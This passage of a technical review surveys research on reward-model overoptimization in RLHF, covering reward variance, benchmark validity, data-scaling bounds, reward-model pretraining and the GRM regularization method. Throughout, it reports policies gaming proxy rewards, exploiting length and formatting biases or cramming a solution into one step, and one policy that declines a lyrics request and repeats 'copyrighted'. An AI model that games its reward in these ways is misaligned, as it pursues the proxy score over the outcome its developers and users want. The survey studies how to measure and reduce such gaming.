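These correlations come from six reward models, and the artificial one strongly influences them. Reward variance and on-policy accuracy (accuracy on the policy's own answers) rank the five trained proxies in the same order, so results from those five can't show which of the two mattered. The experiment establishes that perfect accuracy isn't enough for fast learning, but it is weaker evidence that variance matters more than on-policy accuracy. The trained proxies do show that off-policy accuracy can be misleading, because the proxy with the highest off-policy accuracy (76.2%) had the lowest on-policy accuracy.

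Reward variance also mainly affects how fast a policy learns, which is separate from where gold reward peaks. With longer training, gold reward under the proxies leveled off sooner than under direct training on gold reward, and sometimes fell. Accuracy still helped when progress was measured against KL divergence instead of training time, since policies trained on accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower divergence. Policies trained on proxies with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy learned slowly and tended to overoptimize.

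Reward variance depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with several Pythia and Llama policies and four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy and raised proxy reward the most, but it did not produce a matching gain in gold reward. High reward variance makes a policy learn quickly from the reward model's errors as well as from its accurate rewards.

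### Where accuracy does predict outcomes

Accuracy can predict robustness well when the test resembles the task, especially for best-of-n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five public sets of problems with checkable answers, including math, science and code, with 32 candidate answers per prompt. They tried to predict which combinations of reward model and task would give more correct answers at a lower n. A statistic based only on the top eighth of reward scores separated these combinations from the rest with a score of 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ordinary ranking accuracy achieved 0.972, a difference within the margin of error.

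Such failures were rare, and the clearest ones were all in code generation. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, correctness on coding problems peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With Starling-7B, choosing by score reduced correctness from the start, and the loss was 16.5 points. These reward models had common, serious faults that both measures could detect. With 32 candidates per prompt, a flaw that affects 0.1% of answers would appear for only about 3% of prompts, so the experiment can't rule out rare flaws that matter at larger n. In simulations where worse answers had noisier scores, Gui and colleagues found a failure at a ranking accuracy of 82.8%.

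How well a test predicts overoptimization depends heavily on how researchers build it. Kim and colleagues compared 16 ways of testing 14 reward models on math problems. They measured overoptimization as the area between the proxy and gold curves, then calculated how much of its variation each test explained (r²). The results below are for one of their two policies, a 7-billion-parameter math model, with correctness as the gold reward.

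| Correct solutions in the test | Wrong solutions in the test | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 base model | 0.03 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 base model | 0.18 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The top row follows the design of the math part of RewardBench. Its human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and often skipped steps, while machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model could get many pairs right by recognizing style or length, without checking the math. In the bottom row, a reward model succeeds only if it scores all three correct solutions above all three wrong ones, which is much harder to do with a shortcut. Variety among the wrong solutions also mattered. When Kim and colleagues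 used three stylistic variations of a single wrong solution, r² was only 0.21.

An r² of 0.94 is strong evidence that a well-designed accuracy test can predict how far proxy reward will depart from gold reward in best-of-n up to n = 1,024, at least in math. It doesn't show that accuracy predicts the turning point, because the area measure also counts gold reward that merely rises slowly. Kim and colleagues also found that the tests that best predicted overoptimization were not the best at predicting PPO results. One test had an r² close to 0.9 for overoptimization but only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. They compare this to Goodhart's law, but with only 14 reward models, the gap could be chance.

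Wen and colleagues likewise found that extra answers per prompt slightly improved prediction. With five answers instead of two, the rank correlation between accuracy and outcome rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The quality of the test answers mattered more than whether they came from the policy itself, which brought no consistent benefit. For best-of-n, the most useful comparisons were between middling and poor answers, whereas for PPO they were between very good and middling ones. PPO moved the policy further, so the reward model had to distinguish between better answers. Rewording the test prompts made accuracy less predictive for PPO, but had less effect for best-of-n.

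### Benchmarks checked against trained policies

Some recent benchmarks report how well their scores match the results of optimization. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced one with over 18,000 prompts and found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies after RLHF. Top models have similar RewardBench scores, and the small differences may be a poor measure of quality. Developers may also have tuned their models to RewardBench.

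In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduce a successor to RewardBench that uses mostly new prompts and tests whether reward models can pick the one good answer out of four. They report that scores on it correlate strongly with best-of-n performance but are only a "helpful signal" for PPO. Even with a high-scoring reward model, PPO results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the best reward model depends on the policy.

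The predictions are weaker where people's preferences differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models recognize what individual users want, has a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. These correlations are higher than those of the two benchmarks it was compared with (0.03 to 0.14), but too low to choose a reward model by.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) test robustness more directly in *reWordBench* by transforming a reward model's inputs and checking whether its judgments change. When they trained reward models to be more robust to these transformations, the resulting policies won up to 59% of comparisons against policies trained with a standard reward model. The gain is modest, and we can't tell from win rates alone whether the turning point moved.

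Shang and colleagues instead adjusted accuracy to account for how harmful each mistake is. Underrating a mediocre answer, for example, can even help if it stops the policy from settling on that answer before finding a better one. The adjusted measures usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy, although the correlation was still sometimes weak.

Luo and colleagues' robotics work provides the most direct check. Before training, they sorted the initial policy's failures by type and compared the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures might replace. This comparison correctly predicted whether training would make wrong-object failures more common in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. The check required 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A similar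 check should be possible for language models, but it can only cover failures that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to label.

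## Do more data, larger models or dedicated pretraining delay the decline?

The most direct ways to improve a reward model are to train it on more comparisons, build it from a larger language model, or pretrain it on a related task before it learns from human preferences. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked later and higher with larger proxy reward models, but they found no clear rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues have since derived a rule in which more comparisons raise the peak, but very slowly.

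### A ceiling set by the amount of data

Their theory reduces the policy's task to choosing from a long list of possible answers. Each answer's gold reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The dataset contains M comparisons between pairs of answers. A policy can use these comparisons in any way, provided it stays within K nats of a starting policy that ignores rewards. Its average gain in gold reward then has a ceiling:

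gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum. The first uses a standard inequality from information theory: if a distribution moves by K nats, the new average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f). Take f to be t · (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy rewards follow the bell curve, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

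gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second half counts answers and doesn't use K. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the other answers, so choosing one yields μ on average. A policy therefore can't do better than pick the best relevant answer in the dataset. The highest of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, and the full calculation replaces N with 1 + 2pM.

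Neither half depends on how the reward model works, so within this theory the ceiling applies to every reward model. Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable proxy comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling if the dataset compares every pair among about √(2M) answers and both K and p√(2M) are large. Noisy labels don't change the form of the result.

The formula implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The amount of KL worth allowing grows with log M, so the same increase in data raises it by about 6.2 nats, which in best-of-n means 500 times as many candidates.

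The theory is much less precise about where the useful budget ends. The upper bound levels off at log(1 + 2pM) nats, and the guaranteed gain levels off at about half that. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, these limits are 13.3 and 6.7 nats, which correspond to best-of-n sampling with n = 1.6 million and n = 2,100.

The theory also doesn't explain why gold reward falls. Its ceiling on gold reward never decreases as K grows. In the construction that nearly reaches this ceiling, the proxy gives each answer its expected gold reward given the data, so average proxy reward equals average gold reward and no overoptimization occurs. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization, but their theorem shows only that the extra optimization stops helping.

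### Data and the height of the peak

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, enough for 300 comparisons per prompt. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats.

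For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√(log M) fitted the peak heights with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve in √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M. The fit was almost as close for the larger proxies, with R² values of 0.989 and 0.972. The curve also fitted well when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Because a and b are free parameters, the measured gain need not rise by exactly 40%.

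The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M had an R² of 0.990, which was not significantly different from the fit of √(log M). With a third of the labels randomly flipped, log M fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range but differ beyond it, where another 500-fold increase in data would add as much gold reward as the last one if log M is right, and 77% as much if √(log M) is.

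Two features of the design limit what the result shows about delay. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. Also, the prediction that the useful KL budget grows with log M concerns the location of each peak, but they fitted only its height.

More data does not always delay the decline. Khalaf and colleagues trained very small Pythia proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with four random seeds per setting, and used them to choose among 12,600 answers per prompt. A rise and fall in gold reward was more apparent with less data and with noisier labels. But when this pattern is absent, gold reward can simply have fallen throughout. They suggest that the errors of a proxy trained on more data may appear at small n, so that gold reward declines from the start. In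 a few runs, gold reward was flat or falling at first and rose suddenly at large n, so an experiment that stopped early would have underestimated those proxies.

Aouad and colleagues found the same form of growth at all three model sizes, but they fitted each size separately and did not estimate the effect of size itself. Their theory has no term for model size.

### Where a representation enters the theory

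In this theory, a representation matters only through p, which the paper describes as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes across prompts. Since p multiplies M inside the logarithm, making p ten times larger has exactly the same effect as collecting ten times more comparisons. The table gives the upper limit on the gain, in units of σ, when K is large enough not to affect it.

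| p | 600 comparisons | 300,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 5.2 |

Increasing p from 0.01 to 1 raises the ceiling by 66% for the small dataset but only 24% for the large one. If representations work this way, improving them helps mainly when comparisons are scarce.

This probably understates what a good representation can do. The theory assumes that rewards are independent, so learning that one answer is good provides no information about similar answers. Taken literally, it predicts almost no gain in the researchers' experiment, where the test prompts and their answers were new. Gold reward still rose because the proxies generalized from the answers they had seen.

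Suppose instead that gold reward is a fixed weighted sum of features in the hidden state. Once a reward model has estimated the weights, it can rank answers that no one has compared. The first half of the proof still holds, but the second fails because answers outside the dataset no longer have an average reward of μ. If scores and rewards follow bell curves, the gain is about ρσ√(2K), where ρ is the correlation between the model's scores and gold reward. A representation that raised ρ from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore increase the gain by half at every level of pressure. In the original theory, if p started at 0.01, no value of p could do this for the large dataset. However, this alternative is too optimistic because it leaves out features that stop tracking quality under pressure.

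### Pretraining a reward model to tell policies apart

Human comparisons are expensive, so several groups have looked for larger sources of training data. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt

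where π* is the ideal policy. A reward can therefore be read as a measure of the difference between two policies, and a model can learn to recognize such differences without human labels.

Their method, POLAR, collects answers from many language models. Each training example contains two answers, A₁ and A₂, from one model and a third, B, from another. The reward model receives A₁ as a reference and learns to score A₂ above B:

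loss = −log σ( r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B) )

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. A shorter second stage uses human rankings of three answers. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second above the third. During reinforcement learning, every prompt comes with a reference answer, and the policy receives reward for answers that the reward model scores as close to it.

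Dou and colleagues built versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one chose the answer people preferred in 81.0% of science and technology comparisons, against 54.8% for the best conventional reward model, and in 85.5% of creative writing comparisons, against 57.9%. The test supplied the top-ranked answer as a reference. The researchers also tried giving this reference to the conventional models, which had not learned to use one.

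The policies trained with POLAR improved too. The 7-billion-parameter POLAR reward model raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's average score across 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3. Conventional reward models raised it to between 47.7 and 49.6, and some of the policy's skills deteriorated. One of them lowered its coding score from 70.7 to 59.2, whereas POLAR raised it to 72.1.

Dou and colleagues also retrained the reward model without its pretraining, and then without either pretraining or reference answers. The table shows the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 policy after training with each version.

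| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| No pretraining, no reference answers | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Reference answers only | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Reference answers and pretraining | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Pretraining accounted for about half of the total improvement with the smaller reward model and just over a third with the larger one. The versions without pretraining were competitive at predicting human preferences, so the benefit appeared mainly in reinforcement learning. Similarly, the two POLAR models were about equally accurate, but the larger one improved the Llama policy by 3.6 points more. For two of the other three policies, the difference was only about half a point.

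This is good evidence that pretraining can improve a reward model in ways that accuracy tests miss. But the scores come from the end of training, and showing a delay would require curves of gold reward against KL divergence. Pretraining the reward model might make gold reward start to fall later, or it might separate ordinary answers more clearly and so teach the policy faster. The reference answers also make the result harder to interpret, because a policy has less room to exploit a score that depends on resemblance to a good answer. With the smaller reward model, conventional training left the policy's math score slightly below its starting level, and adding reference answers was enough to prevent this. However, the reference answers alone don't explain the gains, because fine-tuning the policy directly on them left its average at 56.44.

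Telling policies apart is also an odd proxy for quality. Language models have recognizable habits of phrasing and formatting, and a reward model can lower its pretraining loss by detecting any of them. It then has to learn from the human rankings which differences matter.

### Pretraining on votes from public forums

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, kept the usual objective and scaled up the data. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one.

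The effect of more data depended on the type of test. On adversarial tests, which contain well-written answers that are wrong or off topic, loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On tests with verifiable answers, such as math and code, only the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving as the data increased. On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no lasting improvement.

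The result most relevant to overoptimization is that large-scale pretraining can reduce reward models' reliance on length, which policies are known to exploit. Early in training, the models relied on length more heavily than the voters did. They ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. With more data, accuracy slowly rose on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and held steady on the rest, while the correlation between scores and length tended to decline. Wang and colleagues suggest that the flaws policies exploit may come from insufficient training data. Their tests support this for fixed sets of answers, which no policy had optimized against the reward model.

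Pretraining also helped after fine-tuning on human preferences, especially when preference data was scarce, as the theory with p inside the logarithm would predict. On the adversarial test OffsetBias, pretraining raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 78.9% to 86.6% after fine-tuning on 7,000 comparisons, but only from 83.4% to 85.7% after fine-tuning on 800,000. It slightly lowered the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons.

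The same 7-billion-parameter models then chose the best of 64 answers to prompts from Arena Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge. Pretraining raised the score from 65.9 to 70.3 with the smallest preference dataset and from 72.4 to 74.6 with the largest. In a reinforcement learning run with in-house preference data, it raised the final Arena Hard score from 91.1 to 93.1. Each result compares policies at only one level of optimization pressure. Best-of-64 is only about 3.2 nats from the starting policy, and a gain at that distance could come entirely from a faster initial rise rather than a later decline.

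How much pretraining helped also depended on the judge. When the researchers used checkpoints from different stages of pretraining to select among 256 answers, Arena Hard scores kept improving up to about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, another benchmark, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs. Alpaca Eval's judge tends to give long answers higher scores, and further pretraining led the reward model to select shorter ones.

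### Pretraining without preference labels

Among studies of pretraining methods, *GRAM* by Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) comes closest to measuring a delay. They first trained Llama models to write two different answers to each prompt, using 400,000 answer pairs without their labels. They then fine-tuned the models to predict which of two answers people prefer. A separate reward model, trained on other preference data, supplied the gold reward.

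In best-of-n sampling with up to 244 candidates, gold reward declined beyond about 3 nats (n = 54) with the baseline reward models, and the decline was milder with GRAM. The difference was larger under PPO, where gold reward began to fall early in training with the baselines but kept rising along with proxy reward with GRAM.

These curves track gold reward as pressure rises, but some of the baselines differ from GRAM in more than pretraining. GRAM compares two answers, whereas a standard reward model scores one at a time, and its fine-tuning uses label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. One baseline shared both features and lacked only the pretraining. Policies trained with it won 8.8% of comparisons on Alpaca Eval, compared with 12.6% for policies trained with GRAM. Pretraining therefore probably helped, but these are again final scores, which don't show when a decline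 began. The best-of-n curves also stop at 4.5 nats, too soon to show how far the turning point might have moved. A successor, *GRAM-R²* (2025), uses unlabeled data to teach the reward model to explain its judgments, and reports better ranking and RLHF results.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares two reward models that score each step of a solution, one trained with supervision and the other without. The researchers held the dataset and base model fixed and used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The policy trained with the unsupervised reward model began to exploit its reward substantially later, but it also stayed closer to its starting point, so part of the delay may only mean that it changed more slowly. Another policy, trained with a fine-tuned version of the unsupervised reward model, no longer gave trivial answers but instead exploited the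 reward by packing the entire solution into one long step.

The pretrained representation may sometimes already be good enough. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reward models for images and captions that keep a pretrained network frozen and train only a linear head, which has 2,048 weights in the 2-billion-parameter version. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks without any human preference labels. Benchmark accuracy leveled off regardless of what the researchers changed about the training, and a model's benchmark rank did not predict its rank in best-of-n. The direction the head learned depended on which bad examples the researchers generated. The only kind of supervision that improved results in actual use came from running automatic checks that take little compute on the policy's own outputs.

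## Does keeping the reward model able to generate text help?

Freezing the pretrained network, as those image reward models do, leaves its representation intact. Most developers instead train the whole network together with a new reward head. This usually raises held-out accuracy, but it can damage features learned in pretraining. One proposed remedy is to keep training the reward model to predict text while it learns to score answers.

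### How a new head damages old features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studied this damage in image classifiers by comparing fine-tuning a whole pretrained network with training only a linear head on frozen features. Averaged over ten tests, fine-tuning was more accurate on images like the training images (85% against 83%) but less accurate on images of a different kind (59% against 66%).

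The problem starts with the new head, whose weights are initially random or zero. Its early outputs are wrong, and training corrects them by changing the head and the features together. But the features change only for inputs like those in the training data.

Suppose each input has two coordinates, the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, h = x₁ + x₂. The head is a single number w that multiplies h, and every training example has x₂ = 0. If h stays frozen, training sets w to 2 and the model is right everywhere. If w starts at zero and both parts train together in small steps, w reaches only 1.25 because the feature's weight on x₁ also grows, from 1 to 1.6. Their product is 2, so the model fits every training example. But the feature's weight on x₂ is still 1, so the model computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

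Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove that it occurs in larger linear networks too, and that stopping training early does not prevent it. Training the head first and then the whole network largely prevents it, and in their experiments this raised accuracy on unfamiliar images by 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Distortion matters most when the pretrained features are good and the new inputs differ greatly from the training data. With weaker features or a smaller shift, ordinary fine-tuning could beat the frozen network on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

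For a reward model, the unfamiliar inputs are the answers a policy gives after heavy optimization. Distorted features could therefore make scores wrong on those answers while leaving them accurate on ordinary ones.

### Two heads on one hidden state

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, apply this idea to reward models. An ordinary reward model discards the language model head, the layer that turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps it beside the reward head, and both heads read the same hidden state. Training minimizes

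(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

where the reward loss is the usual Bradley-Terry one. This α is a weight, 0.01 by default, and is unrelated to the α of the gold reward curve. GRM needs no extra data and no second reward model.

Yang and colleagues tried three text-generation losses. In these losses, π(y|x) is the probability that the language model head gives answer y to prompt x, y₊ is the answer people chose, y₋ is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function.

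- SFT (supervised fine-tuning): −log σ(β log π(y₊|x))
- DPO (direct preference optimization) without a reference model: −log σ(β log π(y₊|x) − β log π(y₋|x))
- DPO: the same, after dividing each probability by the one that the original model π₀ gives

With β = 0.1, the SFT version is close to a tenth of the standard loss, −log π(y₊|x). This is because the log-probability of a whole answer is normally a large negative number, and −log σ(z) is almost equal to −z when z is very negative. Yang and colleagues got about the same accuracy when they used the standard loss with a tenth of the weight.

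### The adversary in the derivation

The losses come from an argument about an adversarial policy. Yang and colleagues start with a reward model that should predict people's choices and also leave a policy little to gain:

minimize: reward loss + γ · max over π of [average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)]

Here γ sets how much weight the adversary gets. π*, the optimal policy under a KL penalty, achieves the maximum. The maximum depends on a sum over every possible answer, which would take too much computation.

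To get around the sum, they use the freedom to add a constant to all scores, and set the constant so that the chosen answers score zero on average. The adversary's gain then equals

−β × average over chosen answers of [log π*(y₊|x) − log π₀(y₊|x)]

Since π₀ is fixed, shrinking this gain requires making the chosen answers more probable under π*, which is what an SFT loss does. The DPO loss comes instead from rewriting part of the ordinary reward loss in terms of π*.

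Up to this point π* is a function of the reward model, so lowering the SFT loss reduces what an adversary can gain. But finding π* requires the same compute-intensive sum, so Yang and colleagues replace π* with the language model head, which has its own weights. This removes the guarantee, because the language model head and the reward head share only the hidden state. The language model head could give the chosen answers high probability while the reward head still overrated apologies.

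One of their side experiments suggests that much of GRM's benefit comes from preserving features. They replaced the preference data in the text-generation loss with ordinary pretraining text from websites, papers and books, which has no role in the adversarial argument. With 400,000 comparisons, this version was about as accurate as GRM. With 40,000, it kept about half of GRM's gain on one unfamiliar test and nearly all of it on another. A simplified loss that stayed closer to the derivation and directly pushed up the chosen answers' scores brought no consistent improvement.

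### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar comparisons

The table shows accuracy for reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the GRM results are for its SFT version. The training comparisons and the in-distribution test come from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers.

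| Training comparisons | Reward model | In-distribution | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen network | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Standard | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen network | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen network | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
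| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 400,000 training comparisons, GRM beat the standard model by only 1.1 points in distribution, but by 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. On these two out-of-distribution tests, GRM trained on 40,000 comparisons also beat the standard model trained on 400,000.

The frozen network stayed near 64% in distribution however much data it had, so the pretrained features aren't enough alone. There is little direct evidence that training distorts those features. The frozen network clearly beat the standard model only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 comparisons, and the two were level on MT-Bench. With more data, the standard model was ahead everywhere. Training may still have damaged some features while improving others, which would explain why GRM kept its advantage.

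The choice of loss mattered little with 400,000 comparisons. With 40,000, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 71.6% for DPO, 76.6% for DPO without a reference model and 78.7% for SFT, which also requires the least computation.

### Under optimization pressure

The pressure tests used different reward models from those in the table. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, supplied the gold reward and labeled 20,000 comparisons. Yang and colleagues trained proxies with 2 and 7 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy against each one.

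The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 405, or 5 nats of KL divergence. With the standard 7-billion-parameter proxy, gold reward reached only about 0.5 and stopped improving after about 4 nats. With GRM, it reached about 1.5 and was still rising at 5 nats.

The PPO runs made one pass over 20,000 prompts with no KL penalty. With the baselines, which included ensembles of three reward models, gold reward began to fall early while proxy reward kept rising. With GRM, both rose. GPT-4o then compared the final policies' answers to 100 prompts. It preferred the policy trained with GRM in 68% of cases and the one trained with the standard reward model in 27%. With the 7-billion-parameter proxies, the figures were 73% and 21%. The GPT-4o comparison is a valuable check because the gold model and the larger proxies are both built on Mistral 7B and could easily make the same mistakes.

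Yang and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the training labels. Most baselines then overoptimized more severely, but with GRM the gold reward still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards.

Higher held-out accuracy can't easily explain a change this large. At the dataset sizes closest to 20,000, GRM's in-distribution advantage was just under 3 points. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only error, raising accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% would increase gold reward by about 12% at any given n, but GRM roughly tripled it. Those accuracies are for the smaller model, but the gap between 12% and a tripling is too large for that to matter much. Higher accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons is a more plausible explanation. With 40,000 training comparisons, GRM raised the 7-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 68.2 to 78.4.

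Even that kind of accuracy can be misleading. Label smoothing raised the same model's RewardBench score from 68.2 to 72.1, but when Yang and colleagues optimized policies against a 7-billion-parameter proxy trained with label smoothing, gold reward fell rapidly and the results were worse than with the other baselines.

How far GRM moved the turning point is less clear. Yang and colleagues didn't fit α or β to the gold reward curves, but Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula gives rough limits. Without GRM, the curve peaks at 4 nats with a gold reward of 0.5, which gives an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.125. With GRM, the curve is still rising when it reaches 1.5 at 5 nats, so α must be between 0.67 and 1.34 and β between 0 and 0.3. GRM therefore raised α, which made gold reward climb faster, and this is enough to account for most of the gap between the curves. But β could have moved in either direction,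 so we can't tell whether GRM also reduced the errors that cause the decline.

The result fits the definition of a delay, since the peak is higher and comes later. But the measured delay is only from about n = 150 to somewhere beyond n = 405, and even the starting point is uncertain because the baseline's curve is flat near its peak. Gao and colleagues tested values of n up to 60,000.

### When other researchers reran GRM

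Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did the closest rerun in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, using the same gold model, policy and range of n. They also added a harder test, in which the proxy's training comparisons came from a different source (Skywork) than the prompts used for optimization. The table shows how gold reward changed with GRM.

| Proxy's training data | Proxy size | Best-of-n | PPO |
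|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the prompts | 2 billion | Rose slowly, then leveled off | Rose quickly, then fell |
| Different source | 2 billion | Fell | Rose |
| Different source | 7 billion | No clear overoptimization | No clear overoptimization |

In the same-source test, GRM still did better than the standard 2-billion-parameter proxy, whose gold reward fell under best-of-n, but it didn't show the steady rise that Yang and colleagues reported. The different-source results are harder to interpret, because the same small proxy improved the policy under PPO but picked worse answers under best-of-n. Best-of-n is the cleaner test because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

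Better tuning might have helped GRM, since Zhang and colleagues were promoting a competing method and report that GRM is sensitive to the weight on the text-generation loss. In their own tests, Yang and colleagues also found lower accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons when the weight was 0 or as high as 0.1. The competing method instead has a second head that uses the hidden state to predict ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Gold reward rose throughout both tests with this method. But that head learns from ratings that GRM doesn't have, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting ratings is inherently a better use of the hidden state than generating text.

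Wang and colleagues, who developed the separately pretrained reward model GRAM, added the SFT loss to standard reward models as one of their baselines. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 72.8% to 71.2% for a 3-billion-parameter one. In-distribution accuracy rose by 3.4 points for the larger model and fell by 2.7 for the smaller. Despite its higher accuracy, the 8-billion-parameter model was of little use for PPO, and the resulting policy won 5.3% of comparisons on Alpaca Eval, against 4.6% before training. When asked for the third verse of a Rick Astley song, the trained policy declined on copyright grounds and then repeated the word "copyrighted" over and over.

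GRM's accuracy gains also shrink when the base model is better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) trained GRM on 40,000 comparisons with the newer Gemma 2 model of the same size. GRM improved accuracy by 1.3 points on HHH-Alignment, compared with 8.4 on the original Gemma, and by 0.9 points on MT-Bench, compared with 3.9.

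They also tested the original Gemma version on RM-Bench, whose hardest comparisons pair a good answer with a worse one that is longer and better formatted. The standard model chose correctly 33.6% of the time and GRM 32.0%, both well below chance. On the easy comparisons, where style doesn't favor the worse answer, GRM scored 78.6% and the standard model 76.4%. A loss that preserves pretrained features doesn't push the model to remove information about length or formatting from the hidden state, because predicting text requires both. The reward head can therefore still use this information, and a policy can exploit it.

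## Does restricting what the hidden states encode help?

GRM tries to preserve what the hidden state encodes. Other methods instead restrict the hidden state by limiting its size, passing it through a bottleneck, or splitting it so that the reward head can read only one part.

### Why hidden states grow during training

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, start from the size of the hidden state. A score is a dot product, so it equals

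r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the norms (sizes) of the reward head's weights and the hidden state, and ψ is the angle between them.

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected scores widens. The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. So even after a reward model ranks its training pairs correctly, training can lower the loss further just by widening the gaps.

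In principle, either w or h could grow. The gradient that changes w has size

(1 − predicted probability of the correct choice) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

Early in training, the two hidden states are close together, so the second factor is small. Later, the predictions are confident, so the first factor is small. In the experiments, the norm of w stayed near 1, so the growth came from h. The distance between chosen and rejected hidden states increased unevenly during training, with a long tail of very large values.

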